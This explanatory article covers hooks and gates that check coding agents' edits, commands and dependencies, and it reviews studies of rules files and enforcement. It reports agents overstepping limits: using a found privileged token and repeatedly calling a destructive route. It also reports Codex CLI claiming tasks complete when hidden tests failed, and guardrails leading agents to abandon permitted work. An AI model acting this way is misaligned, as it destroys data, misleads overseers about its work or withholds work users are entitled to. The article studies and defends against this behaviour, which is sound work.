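# Hooks as a control on coding agents: checks before an edit, after an edit and at the commit

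## How a coding agent changes code, and where a check can run

A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent may change many files, run the tests and commit the result before anyone looks at the code.

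Programmers have long caught mistakes with automatic checks such as formatters, linters (programs that look for suspicious or badly styled code), type checkers, test suites and scanners for passwords left in the source. The same checks work on an agent's code, and they can run at more places, because the software around the model can start another program at fixed points. A hook is a program that runs automatically at such a point, whatever the model decides. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, reviewed the public documentation of the main coding agents and found hooks in OpenHands, Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf.

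### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot open or change a file by itself. A separate program, the harness, runs the model in a loop and carries out its requests. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* shows that in Claude Code, a call to the editing tool contains a file's path, the text to find and the text to replace it with. A call to the shell tool contains a command such as `npm test`.

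A turn starts when the developer submits a prompt, which the harness sends to the model along with the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call. The harness checks whether the call needs the developer's permission, asks for it if so, and executes the call. It then adds the result, such as the contents of a file, the output of a test run or an error message, to the conversation and calls the model again. This can repeat many times. The turn ends when the model replies without a tool call, usually with a summary of what it did.

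The model learns about the effects of its actions only from what the harness puts into the conversation. If a check only writes a fault to a log file, the agent continues unaware of it, but the model will see the fault at its next step if the harness adds it to the tool result.

Because the harness stands between the request and its execution, it can run a hook before or after a call. The loop normally waits while the hook runs. *Tailor Gemini CLI to your workflow with hooks* (Palencia, Wotherspoon and Patel, 2026) explains that Gemini CLI waits for each hook to finish before it continues, and therefore advises developers to keep hooks fast.

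### One change from prompt to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a function that rejects some valid dates. The agent reads the file and proposes an edit. A **pre-write hook** can run before the harness makes the edit, while the file on disk still has its old contents. The hook receives the proposed arguments and can block the edit. For an edit, Claude Code passes the old fragment and its replacement, so a check that needs the whole resulting file has to build it by applying the replacement to a copy. The hook receives the complete new text only when the agent creates or overwrites a file.

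A **post-edit hook** can run after the harness has made the edit. It receives the path of the changed file and the result of the call, and it can read the new version from disk. In an example from Google's *Writing hooks for Gemini CLI*, the script takes the path of a changed TypeScript file, looks for the test file with the matching name and runs only that test. A post-edit hook can't prevent the edit, because the new text is already in the file, but it can send a message or change the file again.

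The agent then adjusts a second file that calls the date function and adds a test. When it is ready to report that it has finished, the **end-of-turn hook** runs. The event passed to the hook contains little about the code. In IBM's agent Bob, for instance, it holds the session's identifier, the working directory and the agent's last message. But the hook can inspect the whole working tree, meaning all the project's files as they now are on disk. It can build the project, run the full test suite or use Git to list the files that differ from the last commit. Anthropic suggests `git status --porcelain` for listing them, because `git diff` misses new files that Git does not yet track. An end-of-turn hook runs too late to prevent any of the edits, but in some agents it can prevent the agent from stopping, so that the agent goes back to work knowing what the fault is.

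A check can also run at the commit. Git records only staged changes, meaning those marked for inclusion with `git add`. Its **pre-commit hook** runs just before Git records the commit, and if the hook exits with a nonzero code, Git abandons the commit. The change to check is now the staged one, which may differ from the files on disk. For example, the agent might stage the repaired function but not the new test. The tests would then pass on the developer's machine, but the commit would lack the new test.

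During a push, Git can run another hook, called pre-push, on the developer's machine. The hook receives the name and address of the remote repository and a list of the branches and commits being pushed, and it can stop the push. The server that hosts the repository can also run a hook, called pre-receive, which can reject the push.

**Continuous integration (CI)** starts after the push. A server fetches the pushed commit into a fresh environment and runs the project's checks there, so uncommitted files and settings that exist only on the developer's machine don't affect the result. CI runs too late to prevent the commit or the push, but it can block the merge into the main branch if the project's hosting service requires checks to pass first.

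### Harness hooks, Git hooks and the tool named pre-commit

The word "hook" covers two mechanisms. A harness hook belongs to the agent and runs on the model's tool calls and turns, so a person editing the same file in a text editor does not trigger it. A Git hook belongs to one copy of a repository. Git runs it on commands such as `git commit` and `git push`, whether a person or an agent issues them. Git hooks are executable files with fixed names, stored by default in `.git/hooks`. Cloning a repository does not copy that directory, so someone has to install the hooks in each copy.

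A harness hook and a Git hook can both run on the same commit. When an agent runs `git commit` through its shell tool, the harness first runs any pre-write hook that covers shell commands. That hook receives the command as a string and has to query Git to inspect the staged change. If the call goes ahead, Git runs its own pre-commit hook on the change. If that hook fails, the command fails, and its output goes back to the model as the result of the tool call. A Git hook can therefore give an agent feedback, as a failing test does, even though Git has no connection to the agent.

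At the pre-commit hook, Git runs one executable file. An open-source tool, also named pre-commit, manages the checks that run at that point. A project lists its checks in `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, which is stored in the repository. Each developer runs `pre-commit install` once, and the tool writes a small script into Git's hook directory. At every commit, the script runs the listed checks on the staged files, with unstaged changes set aside so that the checks read what Git is about to record. A project can use Git's hook without the tool, and the tool can also manage other Git hooks, such as pre-push.

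### What a harness hook receives and what it can return

Claude Code has the most detailed public documentation of hooks. Anthropic lists more than thirty events at which a hook can run. Three of them match the placements inside the agent's turn: `PreToolUse` runs before a tool call, `PostToolUse` after a successful one, and `Stop` when the model finishes responding. A developer registers a hook in a settings file by naming the event, a matcher that limits the hook to certain tools, and the command to run. The file can be kept in the repository so that everyone on the project shares the hook, and an administrator can impose hooks across an organisation. The command is usually a shell script, but Claude Code also allows a hook that has another language model do the check.

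Anthropic gives the example of a hook that blocks destructive shell commands. The model requests the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. This request triggers the `PreToolUse` event. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher, `Bash`, and the command with a narrower condition, `rm *`. Both match, so it runs the script. It would not have run the script for `npm test`, which doesn't match the second condition. The script receives the event on standard input as JSON, a text format for structured data, with the session's identifier, the working directory, the tool's name and the arguments. It finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a JSON object with the decision `deny` and a reason. Claude Code drops the call and shows the model the reason. The turn continues, and the model can look for another way to do the job.

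A script can also refuse a call without printing JSON, through its exit code, the number a program returns to the system when it ends. Code 0 means success. If the script returns code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and passes the model whatever the script wrote to standard error, the channel for error messages. Claude Code treats any other code as a fault in the hook and lets the call go ahead, unless the developer has configured it otherwise. The call also goes ahead if the script crashes.

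Exit code 1 falls in that last group, even though Unix programs conventionally use it to signal failure. Many linters exit with 1 when they find a problem, so if a developer registers such a linter directly as a pre-write hook, it will run before every write but won't block any when it finds problems. Anthropic's documentation warns about this and tells developers to use 2 in policy hooks.

The effect of exit code 2 depends on the event. Before a tool call, it prevents the call. After an edit, the edit stays, and the model sees what the hook wrote to standard error. Anthropic's naming is a little confusing here, because a `PostToolUse` hook can return a decision named `block` that only places the hook's reason next to the tool result. At `Stop`, code 2 prevents the agent from stopping. The model never sees the standard error of a hook that exits with code 0, so any warnings that such a hook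 writes there after an edit don't reach the agent.

A pre-write hook can tighten the developer's permission rules but can do little to loosen them. A hook that finds nothing wrong usually exits with 0 and prints nothing. Claude Code then puts the call through its normal permission flow, where the developer's rules may still forbid it or require a prompt. The hook can skip the prompt by returning `allow`, but Claude Code still applies any rules that deny the call or require the developer's consent. If several hooks return different decisions on one call, `deny` takes precedence over `ask`, and `ask` over `allow`.

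Besides allowing or refusing, a `PreToolUse` hook can replace the arguments of a call before it runs.

The matcher attaches a hook to a tool, but an agent can change a file through more than one tool. A post-edit hook on Claude Code's two file-writing tools does not run if the agent rewrites the same file with a shell command. Claude Code's separate `FileChanged` event fires when a watched file changes on disk, regardless of what changed it, but a hook on this event runs after the change and cannot block it.

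### What five agents allow

Other coding agents also let a hook refuse a tool call before it runs by returning exit code 2. Google's *Hooks reference* describes this for Gemini CLI, and IBM's *Lifecycle hooks* describes it for Bob. Amazon's Kiro and the open-source agent OpenHands use the same code, and OpenHands's developers state that its exit codes match Claude Code's. The agents differ in what a hook can do later in the turn.

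| Agent | Before a tool call | After an edit | End of turn | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Code 2 refuses the call; a hook can also rewrite its arguments | Edit stands; code 2 shows the model the hook's message | Code 2 keeps the agent working | Anthropic |
| Gemini CLI | Code 2 refuses the call; a hook can also override arguments | Edit stands; code 2 replaces the tool result with the hook's message | Code 2 rejects the response and starts a retry | Google |
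| IBM Bob | Code 2 refuses the call; a hook can also rewrite its arguments | Edit stands; the hook's standard output joins the tool result; code 2 has no effect | Code 2 has no effect | IBM |
| OpenHands | Code 2 refuses the call | Edit stands | Code 2 prevents the agent from finishing | OpenHands |
| Kiro | Code 2 refuses the call | Edit stands; code 2 does not block | Code 2 does not block | Kiro |

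The tools differ most at the last placement, the end of the agent's turn. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, a project can require the tests to pass before the agent can finish. Bob doesn't allow this because its hook runs after the session has ended. In *IBM Bob Lifecycle Hooks for Agentic Development*, Eisele (2026) built a partial substitute. One hook runs the tests at the end of a turn and saves a report. A second hook gives Bob the result of the last automatic test run, but only when the developer sends another prompt.

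In Gemini CLI, a hook that runs after an edit and exits with code 2 replaces the tool's real result with its own message, but the file on disk keeps the change. A message that reads like a refusal could lead the model to proceed as if the file were unchanged, so the message should confirm that the edit went through and then describe the fault.

A script that works in one agent may not work in another. A post-edit script written for Claude Code writes its error message to standard error and exits with code 2. In Bob, standard error from that event goes to a log and the exit code has no effect, so the script has to print the message to standard output for the model to receive it. The agents also send scripts data in different formats. Eisele's demonstration scripts accept three input formats: the one IBM documents, the one the installed version of Bob actually sent, and the fields that Codex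 and Claude Code use.

The table will also go out of date quickly. Eisele reported in August 2026 that, in the first release of Bob's hooks, Bob ignored the standard output of a post-edit hook. IBM now documents that Bob appends this output to the tool result, so a hook that could previously only keep records can now inform the agent.

Codex's hooks appear to work similarly to Claude Code's. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a pre-write event that can deny a call, a post-edit event that cannot undo side effects, and an end-of-turn event that can make the agent continue. According to OpenAI, all command hooks that match an event start at the same time, so a hook that refuses a call cannot stop the others from starting. GitHub documents hooks for both the command-line and cloud versions of Copilot, but the two support different events, so a team that uses both has to check which of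 its hooks can run in each.

### Three kinds of hook and four views on placement

Hooks also differ in what they do about a fault. A blocking hook prevents a step until its condition is met. A reporting hook leaves the step in place and reports the fault to the agent. An auto-correcting hook changes the code itself. For example, Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes one that runs the formatter Prettier on each file right after the agent edits it.

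Developers disagree about where to put the control, and their views fall into four groups. Some rely on written instructions to the agent, in a rules file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and add few hooks or none. Others want a hook that blocks a forbidden change before it is written to disk. A third group prefers to check each edit immediately after it is made, and either report the fault or rewrite the code. The fourth prefers to let the agent work without interruption and check the finished change at the end of the turn, at the commit and on the server.

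## The case for written instructions, and what enforcement adds

A developer who wants every amount of money in a project stored as a decimal number can say so in one sentence in `AGENTS.md`, which the harness gives to the model in each session. To enforce the same rule, someone has to write a program that recognises money in source code, maintain it and adapt it to every agent the team uses. Written instructions also add little to the cost of running an agent. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that a series of three tasks in Claude Code cost about 78 cents without a rules file and 3 cents more with a 278-word one.

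Text can also express rules that no program can check. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` files, found rules about the agent's own behaviour in 79.3% of the repositories that had such files, and rules about the code itself in 88.7%. Dhuri's file, for example, instructs the agent to implement exactly what each task specifies. A hook can inspect every line the agent added, but it can't determine whether the developer would consider a new function part of the request.

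Exceptions are easier to state in a written instruction than to program into a hook. An agent that can't make a test pass may change the test instead, which most developers would forbid, but sometimes the test is wrong and the task is to correct it. A hook that refuses every edit to a test file blocks both kinds of change. A written instruction can forbid the edit unless the task calls for it, and the model has the task in its context.

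A rules file can't refuse a change, so it never produces a false block. Dhuri ran automatic checkers for eight kinds of fault over 168 finished changes and read each of the 31 findings without knowing whether the agent had had the rules file. All 31 were false alarms. Fourteen came from a checker for unsafe comparisons of money, which had flagged comparisons of payment identifiers. If these checkers had been blocking hooks, every refusal would have been a false block. They were one researcher's checkers on very small programs, and a mature linter may do better, but the results cast doubt on the idea that any clear coding rule can simply become a hook.

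### How often agents follow the text

McMillan (2026) points out in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that a rules file has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed unless a hook, a linter or CI catches it.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues looked for such misses in real work in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026). They took 621 versions of rules files from public GitHub repositories and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and linked each commit to the version in force at the time. One language model extracted the instructions from the files. Another wrote a script to check each instruction whose effect should be visible in the changed files, such as using camelCase for new method names. The researchers could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant commit.

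The agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Small samples explain part of this split, because half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and an instruction with a single commit can only score 0 or 100%. But 86.2% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still either always or never followed. A team that spot-checks a few rules and finds that agents follow them therefore learns little about the rest.

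These figures are rough. A researcher read 94 of the scripts and found that 27 did not test what the instruction required, most often because the script treated an example in the rules file as a requirement. That error makes compliance look too low. Many scripts also reported compliance when they had found nothing to check, which can make it look too high. The study had no comparison group without the instructions, so some of the compliance may have happened without them.

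A developer can write an exception into a rule, but agents may then follow the rule less often, which weakens this argument for written instructions. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared several phrasings of the same policies. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no difference. With two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, agents followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions.

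Agents do worst with rules that require them to stop working. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on open-source projects' policies for AI-written contributions. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the use of AI in 37% of runs and did the required verification in 42%. None of the four ever followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. In most runs the agents had not seen the policy, which they opened in only 12 of 347. But even when the researchers quoted the prohibition to them word for word, three of the four never refused, and Codex with GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs. The samples are small, but no refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of at most 11.6%, and even at that rate agents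 would break the rule most of the time.

An agent that follows its written instructions does not necessarily write better code. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code 15 real tasks and Codex 17, drawn from three Python repositories. The agents worked with no rules file, with the repository's own file always in context, or with a set of topic pages they could open when needed. Each task ran three times in each condition, and a run succeeded if its code passed the tests from the original developers' change.

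| Agent | No file | Full file in context | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. Khatri estimates that a dependable test for a 10-point effect would need 120 to 200 tasks, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The near misses suggest why the files didn't help. In one task the code had to refresh an access token before it expired, but the agent wrote a retry that ran after the failure, a mistake that no general guide to the repository would have corrected.

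The text did change how one agent worked. In a repository whose instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per task without the file, 2.44 times with it always in context and 1.67 times when it could open the same text on demand. This result rests on very few tasks, and Khatri found it only after the fact, but it shows a use of text that a hook can't easily replace. A hook could block the slow command only after the agent tried to run it, and the developer would still have to allow the full run when it was needed.

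### A rules file beside a gate

Dhuri's experiment, published in November 2026, tested a rules file on ordinary coding tasks and on forbidden actions, and compared it with an enforced barrier. The experiment used Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. Dhuri built 20 small Python web applications, each with a three-step task and tests that the agents could not read. Claude Code worked on all 20 and the other agents on 12. They did the tasks without a rules file, with the 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of the same length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

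The finished code passed 98.2% of the hidden tests on average without the file and 90.9% with it. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex CLI, whose pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the extra text in its context did not cause the drop.

The cause was a line about repeated requests. It required any handler that can be retried, such as a payment call, to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no further effect. The handler had to require an idempotency key from the caller so that the server could recognise a repeat. Elsewhere, the file required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not mention such keys. The file also told the agent to interpret ambiguous requirements as strictly as possible, and Codex CLI did so.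 It required the idempotency key on routes that the task had not named, including one that issues access keys, but the hidden tests never sent an idempotency key. Codex CLI's own tests matched its interpretation and passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete although the code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

Dhuri concludes that a rules file is advice, not a control, because three agents read one of its lines one way and a fourth read it another way. That seems right, but the result is a poor argument for enforcing such rules. Codex CLI followed the rule, while the agents that scored well put the task first. A hook that required the key on every route that changes data would have forced Codex CLI's reading on all four. An agent can sometimes make up for a badly written rule, but a hook would enforce it every time. Dhuri had not planned the conflict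 between the task and the rule, and accepts that Codex CLI's reading is defensible. The rules file also had little chance to show a benefit because, on Dhuri's reading of the checkers' findings, the agents made none of the targeted mistakes even when they worked without the file.

The evidence for enforcement comes from the forbidden actions. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode each faced four boundaries:

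- a service that refused the approved request, next to a documented older route marked "do not use";
- an expired access token, with a more powerful token lying in another file and a route that destroys data;
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address;
- a file that recommended an invented package.

The rules file had one added rule for each boundary. At the three boundaries that involve web requests, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a local mock service. The gate compares each request with a fixed list, without using a language model. If a request is forbidden, the gate returns an error and logs the attempt. It filters network traffic rather than tool calls, so it isn't a harness hook. But like a blocking pre-write hook, it acts before the request takes effect, regardless of what the model has read or decided.

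Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five were OpenCode's, and the gate blocked every attempt. In one run with the file, OpenCode tried the destructive route seven times, using four different HTTP methods. A blocklist that covered only the documented method would have let some of those requests through.

The experiment can't show how many of these attempts the rules file alone would have prevented. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the gate, but an error in the run script applied the gate at those three boundaries to every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate there, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. The package boundary had no gate, but no agent added the invented package in the 30 runs with the rules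 file or with no file, so those runs can't show whether the file made a difference either. Each combination of agent, repository and file ran only once, and each condition had 15 runs per boundary, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri had set in advance as the minimum for a verdict.

One result does suggest that the written instructions had some effect. In all five runs without the instruction file, OpenCode used the powerful token it had found. The file forbade credentials not given for the task, and in five runs with it, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to stop one attempt. A rule that an agent follows most of the time leaves fewer attempts for the gate to stop.

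Dhuri cites a direct comparison of written instructions and enforcement on the same rules. It comes from ContextCov, a system by Reshabh Sharma that turns the rules in `AGENTS.md` into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone. Enforcement added about 21 percentage points, but more than a tenth of cases still broke the rules.

### Guardrails learned from past failures

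Better-written instructions might narrow that gap. Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, wrote rules from recorded failures of coding agents, such as edits to unrelated files, weakened tests and invented results. They used 461 traces from 282 tasks, where a trace is the full record of a run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. From each trace they extracted one finding (the situation, the action and the outcome) and turned it into a rule with up to five parts: when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of work it covers. For the failing test described earlier, the rule forbids changing the test unless the task explicitly requires it, and directs the agent to fix the code and rerun the test.

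Dai and Wang merged the duplicates, which left 15 guardrails, sorted by the type of action they concern. Before using a tool, the agent identifies the type of work and loads only the relevant guardrails. AgentGuard does all of this through text in the model's context, and doesn't intercept anything or change permissions.

They then tested it on 100 new tasks. Claude Code, using Claude Haiku 4.5, ran each task three times with the guardrails and three times without. Every task contained one step designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. Three reviewers read all 600 runs. They counted a run as successful only if the agent did nothing abnormal, handled that step correctly and finished all the legitimate work.

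| Outcome, share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Some abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work finished | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is a large effect for text that added 2.5% to the cost of a run. It also shows that instructions can block good work. The guardrails couldn't refuse a tool call, but in almost a fifth of the runs the model read them and gave up something it was allowed to do. The fall in finished work from 49.0% to 42.0% could be due to chance, but the rise in refusals is too large for that. A hook that wrongly blocks a step leaves a log entry, but a developer may have to read the whole run to discover that the model gave up a legitimate step.

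It's unclear how far the results generalize, because all the test tasks used one repository and one small model. Each task also held a trap, so abnormal runs were far more common than in everyday work, and nobody knows how often the guardrails would cause refusals there. The reviewers could also see from the trace which runs had the guardrails. Still, the study shows that instructions don't guarantee compliance, even when researchers derive them from real failures and load them at the right moment. More than a quarter of the runs still contained an abnormal action. A team might accept that rate for untidy edits but is unlikely to accept it for commands that delete data.

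### Which rules can become checks

Voria and colleagues' data give a first estimate of how many rules a program could enforce. Of 2,114 instructions that a researcher had confirmed by hand, 1,145 explicitly stated a concrete action. Of those 1,145, 585 (27.7% of all 2,114) left a trace in the changed files that a script could inspect. An instruction to run the linter isn't counted among the 585, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.

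For hooks the estimate is too low. A harness hook receives shell commands as well as files, so it can detect when the agent starts the linter. It can also run the linter itself, which makes the instruction unnecessary. But an instruction that can be checked in principle still needs a working check. The language model in the study wrote an acceptable script for 62.9% of the instructions, and only about seven in ten of those scripts were correct when a researcher read them. It was a small model on a local machine, and a stronger one would probably do better, but someone still has to review a generated check before it can block an agent's work.

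Whether a hook can enforce a rule depends on whether it can check the facts behind that rule. It can check paths, commands, arguments and code, but not what the developer meant.

| Rule | What a program can see | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Never call the route that deletes records | Method and path of the request | Blocking check, with text to explain it |
| Add no package outside the approved list | Package name in the manifest or install command | Blocking check |
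| Name methods in camelCase | Names in the changed file | Check that reports or corrects |
| Run the linter before committing | The command, or the linter's own result | Hook that runs the linter |
| Never compare money with floating-point equality | The comparison, but not always whether the values are money | Text, with a reporting check at most |
| Do not weaken a failing test unless the task requires it | That the test changed, but not why | Text, or a prompt to the developer |
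| Implement exactly what the task asks | The change, but not the intention | Text |

How strictly to enforce a rule also depends on the harm a mistake would do. A rule against deleting records deserves a blocking check even if the check sometimes refuses a harmless request, since the developer can allow that request by hand but can't always restore the data. A naming rule doesn't justify such an interruption. The rules about money and tests lie in between, because a program can detect that something relevant has happened but can't judge it. For these rules, a hook can return the decision `ask` and leave the judgement to a person, if one is there to answer.

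A rule that is enforced by a check should usually stay in the rules file as well. The agent can then take the rule into account when it plans its work, instead of discovering it through failed checks. The file can also state the rule's purpose, which the check can't enforce because an agent may pass it without repairing the code.

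## The case for blocking before the write

Within minutes of making an edit, a coding agent runs the new code, installs the packages the code needs and makes further changes that assume the edit was right. Developers who favour pre-write hooks want to stop a faulty edit before any of this happens. A refused edit leaves nothing to undo, and the model can correct it in its next step.

The argument is strongest for third-party packages. A project lists the packages it depends on in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` for Python or `package.json` for JavaScript, and a package manager downloads them from a public registry. A package can run a script during installation, so a malicious one can do harm before anyone tests or reviews the code.

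*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a pre-write hook for outdated packages. A model's version numbers come from its training data, which ends at a fixed date, so the version it writes may have vulnerabilities that a later release fixed. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot find outdated versions, but only after someone has pushed the code. By then the agent may already have installed the old version and run it. An instruction to use the latest release might help, but the agent can ignore it.

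### How YUL checks a manifest

YUL runs as a hook in Claude Code and as a plugin in OpenCode. When the agent is about to write a manifest, YUL intercepts the call, extracts every dependency from the proposed text and looks up each package's latest stable release in the registry. Sharma and colleagues call a dependency stale if its declaration rules out that release. In their example, the agent tries to write a `requirements.txt` with three entries, and YUL finds a fault in each.

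| Proposed entry | What the registry shows | What the refusal asks for |
|---|---|---|
| numpy, exactly 1.26.4 | The latest release is 2.5.4 | Version 2.5.4 |
| pandas, below 3 | The latest release is 3.0.6, which the range excludes | A range from 3.0.6 up to, but not including, 4.0.0 |
| numpyfast 0.3 | No such package exists | A real package instead |

YUL rejects the whole write and returns all three faults at once. The agent then proposes a new manifest, which YUL also checks, so if the agent ignores the message, the retry fails again. The file reaches disk only when every entry passes. `pandas>=2` would pass because it permits the latest version, 3.0.6, even though it doesn't name that version exactly.

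An agent can also add a dependency without writing the manifest itself. The command `npm install react@19.3.1` installs that version of React and records it in `package.json`. YUL checks the version in the command before the shell runs it. It lets `npm install react` through, because npm picks the latest release when the command has no version number.

The check for invented packages prevents a known attack. If a model tends to invent a name such as `numpyfast`, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. To test whether YUL would catch an invented package that the agent hadn't looked up, Sharma and colleagues asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without searching the registry. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the edit. This is a single staged case, but it shows why a team might want a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

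### What changed when the hook was on

The researchers took the ten most downloaded packages from each of six package systems and had a coding agent write a one-line task around each package. One task asks for a Python project for heavy array and matrix computations, which suggests NumPy without naming it. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did all 60 tasks three times with YUL and three times without, for a total of 720 runs. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent never declared the expected package.

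Without YUL, 29% of Opus's valid runs (42 of 146) contained a stale version, as did 39% of DeepSeek's (54 of 139). With YUL, the agents still tried a stale version about as often, in 42 of 144 Opus runs and 54 of 148 DeepSeek runs, but 39 of those Opus runs and 52 of those DeepSeek runs then ended on the latest release. The hook therefore failed to bring a stale version up to date in about 2% of all valid Opus runs and 1% of DeepSeek's.

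| Package system | Opus: stale without YUL | Opus: corrected with YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: corrected with YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | none stale | 0 of 8 | none stale |
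| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | none stale | 0 of 23 | none stale |

Most of the stale versions came from GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs. Jobs refer to reusable actions by tag, and no package manager looks up the tags. Both agents wrote tags from memory, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the stale rate falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

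The agents did well where a tool chose the version for them. Commands such as `uv add` for Python and `go get` for Go fetch the latest release and record it. Neither agent declared a stale version of any PyPI package, so the numpy example shows a fault that didn't occur in the experiment. A team that works only in Python or JavaScript with these models might gain little from YUL beyond the check for invented names.

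A hook helps with Maven because agents don't always look up package versions on their own. Opus queried the Maven registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in only 14. Agents that looked up the version didn't always use it. In one run, DeepSeek found that the latest release of a MySQL package was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

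The counts hardly changed from one repetition to the next, so the evidence is closer to 60 independent tasks than to 180. The counts also cover only the package each task was built around, so they understate how much YUL corrected. In one run YUL made DeepSeek update four actions, but the researchers counted only one.

### The two runs in which DeepSeek rejected the correction

Two of the five stale runs that did not end on the latest release were DeepSeek's. In both, YUL detected the outdated tag and supplied the right replacement, but DeepSeek did not accept it. In one, its reasoning was that version 7 of the action did not exist and that the message might be a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker in text the model reads.

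DeepSeek raised this suspicion in 9 of the 30 GitHub Actions runs with YUL and in two Maven runs. The version was not in its training data because the release was newer. For GitHub Actions, YUL also gave the replacement as a commit SHA, a long string of letters and digits that identifies an exact state of the code. No model could recognise such a string as right or wrong. In some runs DeepSeek checked the strings against GitHub's official tags and then accepted them.

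Opus received the same corrections and voiced no suspicion. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the harness. Anthropic documents that when a hook in Claude Code exits with code 2, the model receives the hook's message with a prefix that names the event, the tool and the hook's command. In the program file, the researchers also found a built-in system prompt instruction to treat feedback from hooks as coming from the user. OpenCode returns the plugin's text as an error from the write tool, without identifying its source. An example in OpenCode's plugin documentation similarly blocks a read by throwing an error that contains only "Do not read .env files".

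To DeepSeek, the instruction to insert an unfamiliar string would have looked like output from a tool that normally reports on files. A real attack could look the same, and a model that obeyed every such message would be easy to exploit. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two agents differ in model as well as harness. Running DeepSeek in OpenCode with and without a label on the message would test it.

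### Deliberate choices of an older version

One Opus run kept an older version for compatibility. Sharma and colleagues count this as a failure of the hook, but it may have been the right decision. Without YUL, both agents pinned the Go package `golang.org/x/tools` at version 0.24, because later releases need a newer Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to support Java development kit 7, both usually chose an old Kotlin release, which DeepSeek found by building the project with successively older releases.

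These choices cast some doubt on the successes too. With YUL, all three stale Go runs ended on the latest release, as did all 22 of DeepSeek's stale Maven runs. If an agent had a good reason for picking the older version in any of these runs, the hook overrode its choice and the experiment counted that as a correction. The experiment checked only the version in the manifest, not whether the finished project still built or supported the platform the task required.

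Refusing a version that the project needs is a false block. The registry lookup was correct, but the rule didn't allow for the exception. YUL applies the same rule to every retry, so an agent can't get past it by explaining why the project needs the older release. A team could fix this with a short list of approved exceptions that the hook reads and the agent can't edit.

### How far the guarantee reaches

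Sharma and colleagues claim YUL guarantees that an agent never writes, downloads or runs a stale dependency. The other two failures contradict this. In both, Opus declared an old version range for the Rust package `windows-sys` in a part of `Cargo.toml` that applies only to one type of Windows machine. YUL's parser didn't read that part of the file, so the stale declaration passed.

The authors can fix that gap because `Cargo.toml` allows only a fixed number of ways to declare a dependency. They can't do the same for `setup.py`, an older Python format in which the manifest is itself a program. One DeepSeek run built its package list with the line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`. To find every dependency in such a file, YUL would have to run it, but the hook is supposed to check the file before it runs. The authors therefore advise projects to use formats that contain only data, such as `pyproject.toml`.

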